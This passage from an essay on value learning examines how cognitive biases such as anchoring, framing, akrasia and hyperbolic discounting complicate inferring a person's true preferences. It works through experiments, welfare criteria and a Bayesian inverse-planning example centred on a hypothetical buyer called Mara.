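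The published averages allow a rough estimate of w. If the students' digits were spread evenly, the lowest and highest fifths had anchors of about $10 and $90. Under the formula, their average prices should differ by $80 × w. The keyboard gives w = 0.49, the chocolates give 0.14, and the other four products fall between 0.21 and 0.32. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each fifth had only eleven students. A value of 0.3 is a reasonable guess, but a learner that used it for everything would correct the chocolates too much and the keyboard too little.

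The noise experiments are a more serious problem for the weighted average. The anchors of 10¢ and 50¢ were 40¢ apart and the average prices were 19.78¢ apart, so w is 0.49. Both groups' averages then imply a true value of about 69¢, but people without an anchor asked for about 44¢. If the true value is 44¢, no weight between 0 and 1 can produce the 59.60¢ that people asked for after considering 50¢, because a weighted average of 44¢ and 50¢ can't exceed 50¢. Ariely's own account would allow the higher price, since someone who refuses 50¢ has to ask for more than 50¢ to be consistent.

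In the auction, one set of students had first considered 10¢ and another had considered $1.00.

| Length of noise | Average bid after 10¢ | Average bid after $1.00 | w in the formula above | w if the averaging is by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 24¢ | 47¢ | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 30 seconds | 38¢ | $1.32 | 1.04 | 0.54 |
| 60 seconds | 67¢ | $2.11 | 1.60 | 0.50 |

Two of the weights in the fourth column are impossible. The last column comes from a different formula, price = V^(1−w) × A^w, in which the anchor A multiplies the price instead of adding to it. Its weights are at least all between 0 and 1. But it does not rescue the earlier experiment, where it still implies a true value of roughly 63¢. (These are calculations from group averages, so they can reject a formula more easily than they can establish one.)

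It isn't always clear which number to use as the anchor, either. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises and considered an offer before pricing each one. The offers rose from 10¢ to 50¢ to 90¢ for half of the students and fell from 90¢ to 50¢ to 10¢ for the rest. For the third noise, students who had just considered 90¢ asked for 45.3¢, while those who had just considered 10¢ asked for 63.1¢. The first offer still had the larger effect, even though it was for a different noise. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (2023) treats anchoring as a change to the rule an agent uses to revise its beliefs, and connects it with the most recently received information. A learner that followed this description would correct the third price in the wrong direction. To correct it properly, the formula needs a record of the numbers a person has already seen, which nobody keeps outside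 a laboratory.

The formula also assumes that a true value exists, which Ariely and colleagues doubt. They conclude that the students either had no personal values for these ordinary products or could not retrieve them. Their results do suggest that the students' preferences were stable when no money was involved. At the end of one experiment, students ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. The anchor had no detectable effect on the ranking, although it had changed the price by more than two dollars. Perhaps people can rank outcomes from better to worse but have no definite exchange rate between that ranking and money. In that case, the learner should try to infer the ranking, and Mara's $20 is an artefact of the formula.

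### Other mechanisms, other formulas

Two formulas can predict the same prices throughout an experiment but make different predictions about the next situation. The choice between them therefore depends on what causes anchoring, for which psychologists have several theories.

The oldest explanation of anchoring is that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too early. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) turns this into a precise model. A person takes the anchor as her first estimate and repeatedly considers a random change to it. She accepts or rejects each change with a probability that depends on how plausible the new estimate is compared with the old one. Each step takes time, so she settles in advance on the number of steps that best balances time against error on average. This number is small, so her final estimate stays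 near the anchor.

On this account, w varies because it is the outcome of a calculation. Suppose, for simplicity, that each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap. Then w = 0.75ⁿ after n steps, which is 0.32 after four steps and 0.10 after eight. Mara's w would depend on how rushed she was and how much she minded being wrong, so a learner would have to know both. Two experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) support this dependence, since people adjusted less when taking longer was penalized and more when errors were.

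*"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* (2024) places the anchor in a prior belief, which the person then updates. In the simplest textbook case, where the prior and the evidence both follow bell curves, the updated estimate is exactly the weighted average above, with

w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here σ is the uncertainty in the person's own evidence, and τ is the spread of the prior around the anchor. Someone who knows keyboards well has a small σ and so a small w. This agrees with a finding, cited by Lieder and colleagues, that people who are less certain of the quantity anchor more strongly.

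Grau and Bohner (2014) describe three more theories in *Anchoring Revisited*. The first is that people may assume that whoever mentions a number has a good reason to. This can't be the whole explanation of the 2003 results, because the students supplied the numbers themselves. The second is that large numbers may bring other large numbers to mind. The third, which Grau and Bohner call the accepted theory, is that a person who considers whether a keyboard is worth $80 thinks of facts that would make it worth $80, and still has those facts in mind when she names a price. A formula for this mechanism would need a list of what she knows about keyboards and would have to change which of those facts she uses.

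Another proposal is that the anchor changes how people use the number scale without changing their view of the thing itself. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* describes supporting evidence that estimating a raccoon's weight in pounds changed people's estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but rating the raccoon on a seven-point scale did not. If this is right, the learner should correct the prices people name but not choices that involve no such scale, such as swapping the keyboard for a book. The theory would fit the ranking of annoyances. However, *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) notes that recent trials did not reproduce the scale effect, and its own results favour the theory about facts coming to mind.

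Even the formula's linear form is uncertain. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (2026), a mathematical model of group decisions, uses a linear rule because an earlier experiment found that the bias grows in proportion to the distance between the anchor and the correct value. Lieder and colleagues report that this growth has limits, since raising an already absurd anchor has less effect than raising a realistic one. Under the linear rule with w = 0.3, Mara would offer $314 for her $20 keyboard after hearing the number 1,000.

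The bias may also begin earlier than the formula assumes. Grau and Bohner asked 106 students whether quantities such as the length of the Elbe were above or below a given number, and then asked for an estimate. They set some of the numbers one standard deviation from the average guess of an earlier group. About 16% of answers should then have placed the true figure beyond the anchor, but 27% did, so the yes-or-no answers had already shifted. They also found a clear effect on the estimates only among students who had given these extreme answers, and argued that a person's own answer influences her estimate. This comparison is weaker evidence than the shift in the yes-or-no answers, because somebody who has just said that the Elbe is longer than the high anchor will nearly always give a high estimate, whether or not anchoring exists. The shift means that a learner can't correct only the price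 Mara names and treat her earlier answer to "would you pay $80?" as free of the bias.

### From group averages to one person

All these estimates of w describe groups. An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves three tenths of the way to the anchor. It could also mean that three people in ten adopt the anchor outright and the others ignore it, in which case Mara's $38 is probably what the keyboard is worth to her. In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Berthet (2021) points out that most of what we know about how biases affect decisions comes from comparing groups, and warns against concluding that everyone is equally susceptible.

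Measuring one person's w requires her answer both with and without an anchor. Berthet had 163 students estimate facts such as the number of babies born in France each day. Later he showed them an anchor, set at between 0.2 and 1.8 times their own first answer, and asked again. The anchoring score for each question is

(second estimate − first estimate) / (anchor − first estimate)

which is the w of the formula, if the first estimate stands in for the true value. (The paper prints the top line the other way round, which would make ordinary anchoring negative.) He discarded scores below 0 or above 1, and these were 12.57% of all observations. In about one case in eight, then, no permissible weight described what the student did.

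Researchers disagree about whether such scores measure a lasting trait. Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, found them fairly reliable with a procedure that also asked each person more than once. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, gave 78 people a wide range of questions. Anchors shifted the answers to 14 of the 17 usable questions, but people who shifted a lot on some questions were hardly more likely to shift a lot on others. Three of the four scores they tried had a reliability of zero, and the fourth reached 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Different procedures may explain the conflict, since Weber and Röseler compared answers with the true figures and had no unanchored estimate from the same person. If they are right, though, Mara has no stable w that a learner could estimate from her past behaviour.

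The table sets out what an encoding of anchoring requires and how much of it the 2003 experiments provide.

| What the encoding needs | What the 2003 experiments provide | Who would have to supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The form of the function | The direction of the effect, without a mechanism | Psychologists who test the rival theories against each other |
| The strength of the effect | Group averages that imply very different weights | Experimenters who try many anchors on the same good |
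| The value without the anchor | One comparison group, for the noise | Experimenters, if people have such a value |
| Variation between people | Correlations across a class, but no weight for any student | Researchers who test the same people repeatedly |
| When the effect applies, and to which number | Evidence that it outlasts practice and that early numbers matter most | Field researchers who record the numbers people meet |
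| The step from prices to choices | Binding prices in a laboratory | The programmer, who picks the choice rule and its noise |
| A verdict that the number should not count | The experimenters' own judgement | Whoever decides which effects are mistakes |

Most of the rows need more experiments, which psychologists know how to run. The programmer's row is a modelling decision that researchers can test against purchases. The last row is different because no experiment on prices will fill it.

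### Biases are not all the same kind of object

If researchers completed this table for anchoring, they might hope to reuse the result for the next bias by changing a few parameters. In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) put the number of catalogued biases at about 200 and note that no widely accepted theory explains where they come from.

Armstrong ran into the difficulty in 2021 while constructing toy agents with preferences and biases. He found many ways to do it, and none seemed very universal. He attributes this to *type signatures*, a programmer's term for the kinds of input a piece of code takes and output it returns. Preferences have only a few types, either comparisons (this is better than that) or numbers attached to outcomes, while biases alter many different parts of an agent. The table gives six of Armstrong's cases, with Mara's keyboard as the example.

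| Bias | What it alters | How it might affect Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | The calculation of consequences, which covers only what she can work out in reasonable time | She never gets as far as asking whether the keyboard fits her desk |
| Availability | The weight of information she already has | A friend's broken keyboard counts for more than a hundred good reviews |
| Akrasia, or weakness of will | The weights of preferences within the reward function, in favour of the short term | Tonight's pleasure in a new gadget outweighs next week's rent |
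| Prejudice | The set of preferences, which gains one that she would rather not have | She dislikes buying from makers in a certain country |
| Priming | How prominent various parts of the decision process are | A poster of a tidy desk makes her think mainly about looks |
| Feedback loop | The preferences themselves, over time | A shop recommends keyboards until she has become a collector |

The anchoring formula mixes a fixed value with an outside number, but akrasia involves no such number. Correcting for akrasia means changing the relative weights of Mara's preferences. Correcting for a prejudice means deleting a preference, and because prejudices have the same type as other preferences, the learner needs a list of which ones to delete. With a feedback loop, there is no fixed V to recover. Armstrong's example is a recommender system that leads people towards ever more extreme views. Each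 step may exploit a familiar bias, but the loop as a whole is a further departure from rationality. Armstrong concedes that his description of priming is vague, so there is hardly anything to encode yet.

Armstrong notes that most of these biases can be expressed in slightly different ways, with different types. A programmer could write akrasia as a change to Mara's reward function, or as a planner that gives too much weight to the present, with the reward function unchanged. As with her desserts, both versions can predict the same behaviour, but only the first would lead a machine to serve her short-term wishes.

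Combining biases raises another problem, because the result can depend on the order in which they are applied. Suppose the pleasure of having the keyboard tonight inflates its value by half, and Mara also anchors on 80 with w = 0.3. If the inflation comes first, her $20 becomes $30 and her stated price is 0.7 × 30 + 24 = $45. If the anchoring comes first, her $20 becomes $38 and the inflation then raises it to $57. Separate experiments on each bias would not show which order is right.

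### Why the planner does not supply the template

A single format, the pair of planner and reward function, can represent everything in the table. Armstrong thinks it could represent any bias. The definition of a planner doesn't restrict how it gets from the reward function to the policy, so a planner can look up a random number, run out of time or favour the present. For the same reason, the definition gives no guidance on how to write down a particular bias.

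Suppose there are ten possible reward functions and twenty situations with two options each. A policy makes one choice in each situation, and a planner has to specify a policy for each reward function, so a planner consists of 200 two-way choices. Mara has only one reward function, so watching her in every situation would fix only twenty of those choices. The other 180 concern what she would do if she wanted different things. Describing most biases takes far less than specifying a whole planner. The anchoring formula has only a single number w and a rule for finding the anchor, and it fills in the choices that observation leaves open.

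Defining biases through the planner is also circular. Many accounts of what people really want start with their preferences and remove the effects of bias. Armstrong's example is *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, which defines preferences as what people would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of self-control. Anyone who uses such a definition must identify the biases before the preferences, so they can't define a bias as a departure from the best pursuit of those preferences.

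The 2003 experiments avoid the circularity because they show that different digits lead to different prices without assuming what a keyboard is worth to anyone. Given the further judgment that the digits should not matter, a learner can reject any account in which Mara values paying more because her number ends in 80. But it still can't tell whether the keyboard is worth $20 or $35 to her. For that it needs w, which it can't estimate from Mara's prices alone because the digits of her social security number don't change.

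## When a documented effect counts as a mistake

The students in the 2003 experiments paid more if their social security numbers were high. Calling this a "bias" can mean only that the numbers affected what they paid, or also that the numbers should not have. Persad, in *When, and How, Should Cognitive Bias Matter to Law?*, distinguishes a descriptive definition, under which someone is biased if she departs from a certain model of behaviour, from a prescriptive one, under which she also ought to have followed the model. The psychologist David Funder, whom Persad cites, had similarly distinguished errors from mistakes. An error in the technical sense is any difference between a participant's answer and the experimenter's model, so a participant can make one even if the model describes seriously flawed reasoning.

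A learner that ignored every effect labelled "bias" would miss some things that people value. For example, Persad mentions a descriptive definition under which a teacher is biased if she spends more time with her own students than with other teachers' students, and hardly anyone would want a machine to correct that.

### Looking inside the buyer

In Armstrong's three chocolate sales, a random number, a rude vendor and a disgusting taste each change what people will pay. Since the prices look alike, he built a small model to show what might distinguish a bias from a preference. An agent watches a film clip and then names a price for the bar of chocolate in it. In one clip, somebody spins a wheel, which lands on £0.01 or £100. In another, somebody bites into the bar, revealing whether it has nuts. The agent offers £1 after seeing the low number or the plain bar, and £3 after seeing the high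 number or the nuts.

Inside the agent, a modeller interprets the clip and lists the features that matter, and an assessor turns the list into a price. The assessor also receives the clip directly. When the bar has nuts, the modeller lists them. When the wheel spins, the list contains only a question about how much a bar of chocolate is worth, and the wheel's number reaches the assessor directly. Armstrong then adds a normative assumption, roughly that the agent's preferences concern what is on the list and that an influence which bypasses the list is a bias. Under this assumption, the agent's liking for nuts is a preference and its anchoring is a bias.

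A second agent names the same prices, but its modeller lists the number and leaves out the nuts. By the same rule, this agent values paying prices close to numbers it has seen, and its preference for nuts is irrational. Armstrong accepts this conclusion and adds that he wouldn't call such an agent human.

The model may also explain why people disagree about the rude vendor. One buyer notices the rudeness and decides not to reward it, so rudeness is on her list. Another is in a worse mood and bids less without knowing why. People who argue about the case may be imagining different buyers. But the rule depends on finding a part of the brain that lists what matters, and even then it can give the wrong answer. For instance, a buyer's prejudice against makers in a certain country would be on her list, so the rule would count it as a preference.

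### Regret, agreement and irrelevance

Nobody can yet get such a list by examining a brain, so Armstrong also looked for outward signs. His post *Normative assumptions* starts with regret. Regret about an outcome suggests what someone wanted, and regret about the choice itself ("Why didn't I stop to think?") suggests that she pursued it badly. If Mara always regretted the cake and never the fruit, a learner that relied on her regrets would serve her fruit. But she might regret the cake an hour later and also regret the fruit while her colleagues are eating cake. Anchoring usually produces no regret to learn from, because people don't regret an influence they haven't noticed.

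People can also regret a choice because of a theory. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) retell how Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of modern decision theory, reacted to the Allais paradox. He first chose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He then chose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the certain sum in the first choice and the larger prize in the second, a combination his own axioms forbid.

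He then pictured each choice as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only the first eleven can matter, and on those the two choices are identical. This persuaded him to follow his axioms, although he still felt drawn to his original answers. A learner that trusted his second thoughts would in effect be trusting the axioms. It would also learn less than it needs, because the axioms rule out only the combination of his original answers and don't determine which one to change.

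Armstrong's second sign is agreement. If people judge others largely by projecting from themselves, as he suspects, their judgements should mostly match. Most people would agree, for instance, that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. He therefore proposes treating one person's view of what another wants, and of how rational she is, as evidence about her. This would explain why the agent with an irrational weakness for nuts looks so absurd to us.

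The assumption is modest and seems right for the clear cases, but it helps least with cases like the rude vendor, where people disagree. A shared way of judging could also produce shared errors. One candidate is the fundamental attribution error, a supposed tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and underrate their situation. If the tendency is real, people will agree about each other's motives and make the same mistakes. Funder thought that psychologists who criticised people for it had confused description with prescription, so even this example is open to dispute. As the post acknowledges, asking people to flag each other's lies and half-truths would not solve this problem, because it only uses some people's opinions to correct other people's.

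The third sign is that somebody changes his choice for an irrelevant reason. People see this as a failure of rationality, but they don't object when a man prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch. A standard of rationality therefore needs a theory of which reasons are irrelevant as well as rules of logic. To find one, Armstrong varies the chocolate sale again. In one version the vendor insults or compliments the buyer, and in another the insults and the sale are also broadcast to the world. He regards the response to a random number as a bias, the response to a public insult as perfectly rational, and the response to a private insult as something in between.

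He explains these judgements by the stories people tell about themselves. In these stories, people feature a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy, and regard small isolated urges as quirks they could lose without becoming someone else. An anchoring experiment takes place in a calm room and involves none of those emotions, so the only relevant preference is the one for the chocolate, and the effect of the number must be a bias.

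This criterion describes how people argue, but it is a poor test of whether an effect is a mistake. A liking for nuts is as small and isolated as any quirk, yet it counts as a preference. A man who fought a duel had a good story about honour, but he may still have made a terrible mistake. Armstrong admits that the criterion is vague and that other people and cultures would tell the stories differently.

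A commenter on the post extended the point to *money pumps*, which are series of trades that a person accepts one by one, growing steadily poorer. Economists often treat money pumps as proof of irrationality, which they are only if the person doesn't value the trades themselves. Someone who enjoys echoing numbers might pay for the experience, just as other people pay for the cinema.

### Welfare without a true preference

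Economists need to know which choices to respect when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) defines welfare by choice alone, without trying to identify a person's underlying objectives. It describes a choice situation as a set of options plus an *ancillary condition*, a feature such as a default, the time of choosing, or an anchor, which may affect the choice but which the person judging welfare treats as irrelevant. One option is better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, under any ancillary condition. If her choices conflict, the criterion ranks neither option above the other.

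Bernheim and Rangel prove that the resulting rankings never run in a circle, and that every other criterion that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer options. The drawback is that their criterion leaves some options unranked, as Mara's keyboard shows. Under the earlier formula, with a true value of $20 and w = 0.3, her price runs from $14 if her number ends in 00 to $43.70 if it ends in 99. The criterion implies that she is better off with the keyboard than with $10, and better off with $50 than with the keyboard. It doesn't rank the keyboard against $30, and it doesn't identify $20 as the true value, because Bernheim and Rangel don't assume that there is one.

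Her desserts get no ranking. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar conflict between choosing in advance and choosing on the spot. One side trusts the advance choice because temptation is absent, and the other trusts the later choice because the person properly appreciates the reward only then. Bernheim and Rangel hold that patterns of choice can't resolve this disagreement. Asking Mara which choice should count doesn't resolve it either, because an answer she gives the day before is also a choice made without the cake in front of her.

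To apply the criterion, someone still has to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest checking whether a feature would remain if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red when a planner picks it for you, but the number in your head while you are choosing plays no part in the planner's decision. The test works well on the chocolate example, where the taste remains, the number does not, and the rudeness remains only if the buyer still has to endure it at the counter. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.

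To rank more options, they would discard *suspect* choices, those where there is evidence that the person misunderstood what was on offer. Suppose a blind man picks one option after hearing the alternatives described, and another when part of the description is in writing. The first choice is the better guide to what he values. Similarly, when American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right, nobody infers that they want to be run over. On this account, a choice is a mistake if it is made in a suspect situation and the person's choices in other situations contradict it.

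Psychology can help here because it studies attention, memory and forecasting. Whether anchored prices are suspect would depend on the mechanism. If a high number brings to mind only the facts that would justify a high price, the buyer is overlooking something relevant, and her price might be suspect. If she knows exactly what she is buying but has no definite exchange rate between keyboards and dollars, she hasn't misunderstood anything. In that case, anchoring could turn out not to be a mistake, even though it is the effect people most readily call a bias.

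### Inferring the mistake as well

Other economists keep the idea of a true preference and try to infer it together with the errors. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that choices can reveal both, given some extra assumptions. Their example in *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* is a person who accepts a lower payoff to bet that the next coin flip will differ from the last few. Suppose that after three heads she prefers $9 if the next flip is tails to $10 if it is heads. If money is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must think tails more likely than heads, whatever her attitude to risk. The coin is fair, so her belief is wrong. An economist can replace that belief with the correct odds and work out what she would have chosen.

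A taste for betting on tails after a run of heads would explain her choice equally well, so the impossibility theorem still applies to the method. Kőszegi and Rabin rule out such tastes with an assumption they call "painfully reasonable", and few people would disagree. In this example, unlike with many biases, we can also compare her belief with the true odds. Infante and colleagues describe a similar case, in which households fail to pick the cheapest of several tariffs for the same energy. It seems safe to assume that these households would rather pay less.

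They contrast it with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had first received the mug, and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with a mug or with money, so describing the choice as a sale doesn't seem to justify more than doubling the mug's value. But even if the gap is irrational, we still don't know whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. A learner needs to know both that the description shouldn't matter and how much someone would value the mug if it had no effect.

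A second experiment makes it harder to trust Mara's order form. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they were deciding in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. They made all of these choices a week in advance, so trusting advance choices over immediate ones would not settle which were right.

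### Is there a rational person underneath?

Infante and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Hausman's phrase *preference purification* for the general approach of finding the choices that reasoning errors have distorted and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. They object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why it would always have consistent preferences. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, but the slow kind may not qualify as the inner agent. It evolved later, perhaps to support fast thinking, and may not be able to reach decisions by itself.

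Infante and colleagues test the picture with a man called Joe, who goes into a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If his reasoning ranked one above the other, he would take that one wherever it was placed. But his reasoning may not rank them, and he would still feel drawn to whatever is at the front. They can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it. Removing every error might therefore not change the effect of the display.

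If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap with an arbitrary preference, which nobody could discover by studying Joe.

A formula for the display effect hides the possibility that Joe has no ranking of the desserts. Suppose he takes the dessert at the front nine times in ten, whether it is cake or fruit. A learner that adds a bonus b to the front dessert, with β = 1, will estimate that b is about 2.2 and that cake and fruit are worth exactly the same to him. If they were, a slightly bigger slice of cake should make him prefer the cake. But someone who can't rank health against pleasure may stay undecided when the slice grows, so the learner may be wrong to treat the desserts as equal in value.

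Defenders of purification usually reply that they never assumed an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in *On the Econ within* (2016) that Hausman, their most philosophical target, does not fully endorse the approach they attack. A later defence, *The econ within or the econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her preferences fit together. Purified preferences can then be a coherent version of the ones she has, without a hidden reasoner having to produce them.

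This answers the complaint about psychology, but coherence alone can't determine what the mug is worth. Any value from $3.12 to $7.12 would be consistent. Thoma (2020), assessing Sugden's later book, calls the critique powerful.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion approaches the ordinary one as departures from standard rationality shrink, so small anomalies have only small consequences for welfare. With w = 0.05 instead of 0.3, Mara's price for the keyboard would run only from $19 to $23.95, and the dispute about her true value would hardly matter. This result is less reassuring for the anchoring and mug experiments, which are famous because their effects are not small.

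### Effects that may be good judgement

So far the argument has assumed that a feature such as the wording of an offer carries no information. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have challenged this for several well-known biases. People rate a medical treatment more highly when told that 80% of patients survive than when told that 20% die. The two statements are logically equivalent, but speakers don't choose between them at random. They tend to mention deaths when a treatment has more deaths than its rivals, and to use the favourable wording for things they like. Defaults can also carry information, since people who favour organ donation are more likely to make it the default. Someone who draws inferences from the wording or the default is therefore using evidence.

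Suppose Mara has back pain. If a clinic tells her a treatment works for 80% of patients, she will pay up to $600 for it. If the clinic tells her it fails for 20%, she will pay up to $400. If we treat the difference as a bias, the wording raises or lowers her price by $100 and has nothing to do with what she wants, so the treatment is worth $500 to her.

On the information reading, the wording changes her beliefs about something the clinic hasn't mentioned, such as side effects. Let her price be

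price = a + b × P(mild)

where a is the value of the treatment with severe side effects, b is the extra value of having only mild ones, and P(mild) is the probability she gives to mild ones. If the favourable wording leads her to put P(mild) at 0.75 and the unfavourable wording at 0.25, then

a + 0.75b = 600

a + 0.25b = 400

so b is $400 and a is $300. (The figures are invented, but real prices would pose the same problem.)

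Suppose a machine knows the side effects are mild and has to decide whether to buy her the treatment for $600. It should buy on the information reading, under which the treatment is worth $700 to her, but not on the bias reading, under which it is worth $500. If the side effects are severe and the price is $400, the recommendations are reversed. Both readings fit her two prices exactly, but the information reading implies that she strongly wants to avoid side effects, while a machine using the bias reading would discard the evidence for that.

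Experiments can partly settle this dispute, unlike the one over the mug, because researchers can ask people what they believe. Sher and McKenzie did so with a hiring problem. Candidate A had better grades and had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar computer language, while candidate B had written 70. People who saw both candidates offered B the higher salary, but among people who saw only one, those who saw A offered more than those who saw B. Psychologists had generally classed such reversals as irrational.

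Sher and McKenzie asked the participants how much experience a typical applicant would have, and the answers differed greatly depending on which candidates they had seen. They then gave each answer as background information to a new participant, who evaluated a single candidate. These new evaluations showed the same reversal. Sher and McKenzie and two colleagues found a similar result when they described a basketball player's record by shots made or by shots missed.

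These experiments show that inference is enough to produce the effects, but other causes may also have contributed in the original studies, and the researchers accept that some effects of context may have no rational explanation. In the laboratory, experimenters assign the wording at random, so a participant who reads a recommendation into it ends up with a false belief, although the same habit would serve her well elsewhere. A learner should then replace the false belief with the truth, as in the coin example, and keep what the participant's response reveals about her values. For Mara, that means using the actual side effects in the formula, which gives $700 or $300, whereas averaging her two prices would give $500 in either case.

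A reader of *Three anchorings* suggested that even the vendor's rudeness could be informative. If he is still in business despite it, his chocolate may be excellent, which would be a reason to pay more. The reply was that people in an experiment were unlikely to reason like that. In the social security experiment, by contrast, the number everyone gets plainly doesn't come from anyone who knows about keyboards, which may be why *Three anchorings* could find almost universal agreement about it. Because that agreement depends on such a careful design, it may not extend to shops, where a high price is often a sign of quality.

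Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist known for his work on simple rules of thumb, makes the broader accusation that researchers tend to see biases even where there are none. He calls this tendency the "bias bias". Persad cites a summary of his view that people can often get better results by ignoring many variables and acting quickly on less information. Beliefs about coins show the limits of this kind of defence. In four flips of a fair coin, heads-heads-tails occurs somewhere in 4 of the 16 possible sequences, and heads-heads-heads in only 3. Someone who has watched many short series is therefore right that heads-heads-tails turns up in more of them. But she is still wrong to pay extra to bet on tails after two heads, because the next flip is equally likely to be heads or tails.

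Dorst, in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, argues that people who expect a streak to end might not be irrational. In his example, office workers bet on whether a Prius or a Jeep will get the front parking space, which each gets about half the time. Unlike someone betting on a fair coin, they don't know what produces the sequence, so betting on the Jeep after three days of the Prius isn't obviously a mistake. A learner can use Kőszegi and Rabin's inference only where it has the true odds and the person had good reason to know them too.

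Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues offer a different defence in their work on anchoring. If people stop adjusting when further thought would take more time and effort than it is worth, Mara does nothing wrong by stopping early. But the price she names is still too close to the anchor, and a learner with more time than she had should correct it. Whether a person reasoned well therefore doesn't settle whether a learner should take her choice at face value. The learner should keep Mara's response as evidence of what she values if she drew a sensible inference from the clinic's wording, but should remove the distortion if she made sensible use of limited time.

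### Recording a verdict as somebody's verdict

A learner that reads this literature can therefore collect judgements, but each is the judgement of particular people. The entry for the mug should record that some researchers found the gap between the prices unreasonable, by a standard of consistency they accept, and that they could not tell which price was wrong. The entry for the Allais paradox should record that Savage changed his mind but still felt drawn to his original choice. If, as Armstrong assumes, people's views of one another are informative, such entries are evidence about values. The evidence is strong for random digits, because so many people agree about them, and weak for a vendor's rudeness.

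More experiments would greatly improve some entries. Researchers could measure whether a clinic's wording changes Mara's beliefs, or whether she would disown a number's influence on her once she knew about it. They could also ask thousands of people whether owning a mug is a good reason to value it more. But their answers would also be judgements, and a learner would still need an assumption about how much weight to give them before it could put a price on the mug.

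## Inferring preferences with biases written into the model

Once somebody has decided that an effect is a mistake and has written a formula for it, a learner can use the formula with ordinary probability theory. It has three things to work out: the person's reward function R, her beliefs b about the world, and parameters θ that set how strong each bias is in her. As in Bayesian inverse planning, it starts from a prior, an initial probability for every combination of the three, and multiplies this by the probability that the bias model gives to her choices:

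P(R, b, θ | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(b) × P(θ) × P(choices | R, b, θ)

This gives the joint posterior, the probability of each combination given the observed choices. To infer what the person values, the learner takes each reward function and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that include it. A machine acting for her would then pursue R with the best beliefs available and without the biases.

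### A doughnut now and a cost later

Suppose Mara multiplies the value of anything t hours from now by 1/(1 + t), a pattern that psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. A doughnut gives her 4 units of pleasure at once and causes 6 units of discomfort five hours later. A salad gives her 1 unit of pleasure. In the shop, the doughnut is worth 4 − 6/6 = 3 to her and the salad 1, so she takes the doughnut. If she has to order ten hours ahead, the doughnut is worth 4/11 − 6/16 ≈ −0.01 and the salad 1/11 ≈ 0.09, so she orders the salad. Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 4 − 6 = −2 and the salad 1.

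Suppose a learner is given the immediate pleasures but must infer whether the doughnut later lowers Mara's utility by 6 or leaves it unchanged. Its data show Mara taking a doughnut twice in the shop and ordering a salad once, ten hours ahead. It uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 10, which implies few slips, and gives the four combinations in the table equal prior probability.

| Later cost | Discounting | Probability of two doughnuts in the shop | Probability of the salad order | Posterior |
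|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nearly 1 | About 10⁻¹³ | Nearly 0 |
| 6 | None | About 10⁻²⁶ | Nearly 1 | Nearly 0 |
| None | 1/(1 + t) | Nearly 1 | 0.06 | 8% |
| 6 | 1/(1 + t) | Nearly 1 | 0.74 | 92% |

A learner that assumes rationality considers only the top two rows. The row without a later cost is about ten trillion times more probable, so this learner is practically certain that doughnuts are good for Mara and treats her salad order as a very unlikely mistake. Its machine buys her doughnuts and leaves her 2 units worse off each time. More observations make the learner more certain, as long as she visits the shop more often than she orders ahead. The learner that allows for discounting is 92% confident that the doughnut has a later cost, so its machine buys salads. Each further salad she orders ahead multiplies the odds of a later cost by 12.

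This depends on how precisely Mara chooses. With β = 1, an advance order of salad would raise the odds by only about a fifth. Ten hours ahead, both options matter so little to her that her choice is mostly random, so the learner would need many such orders.

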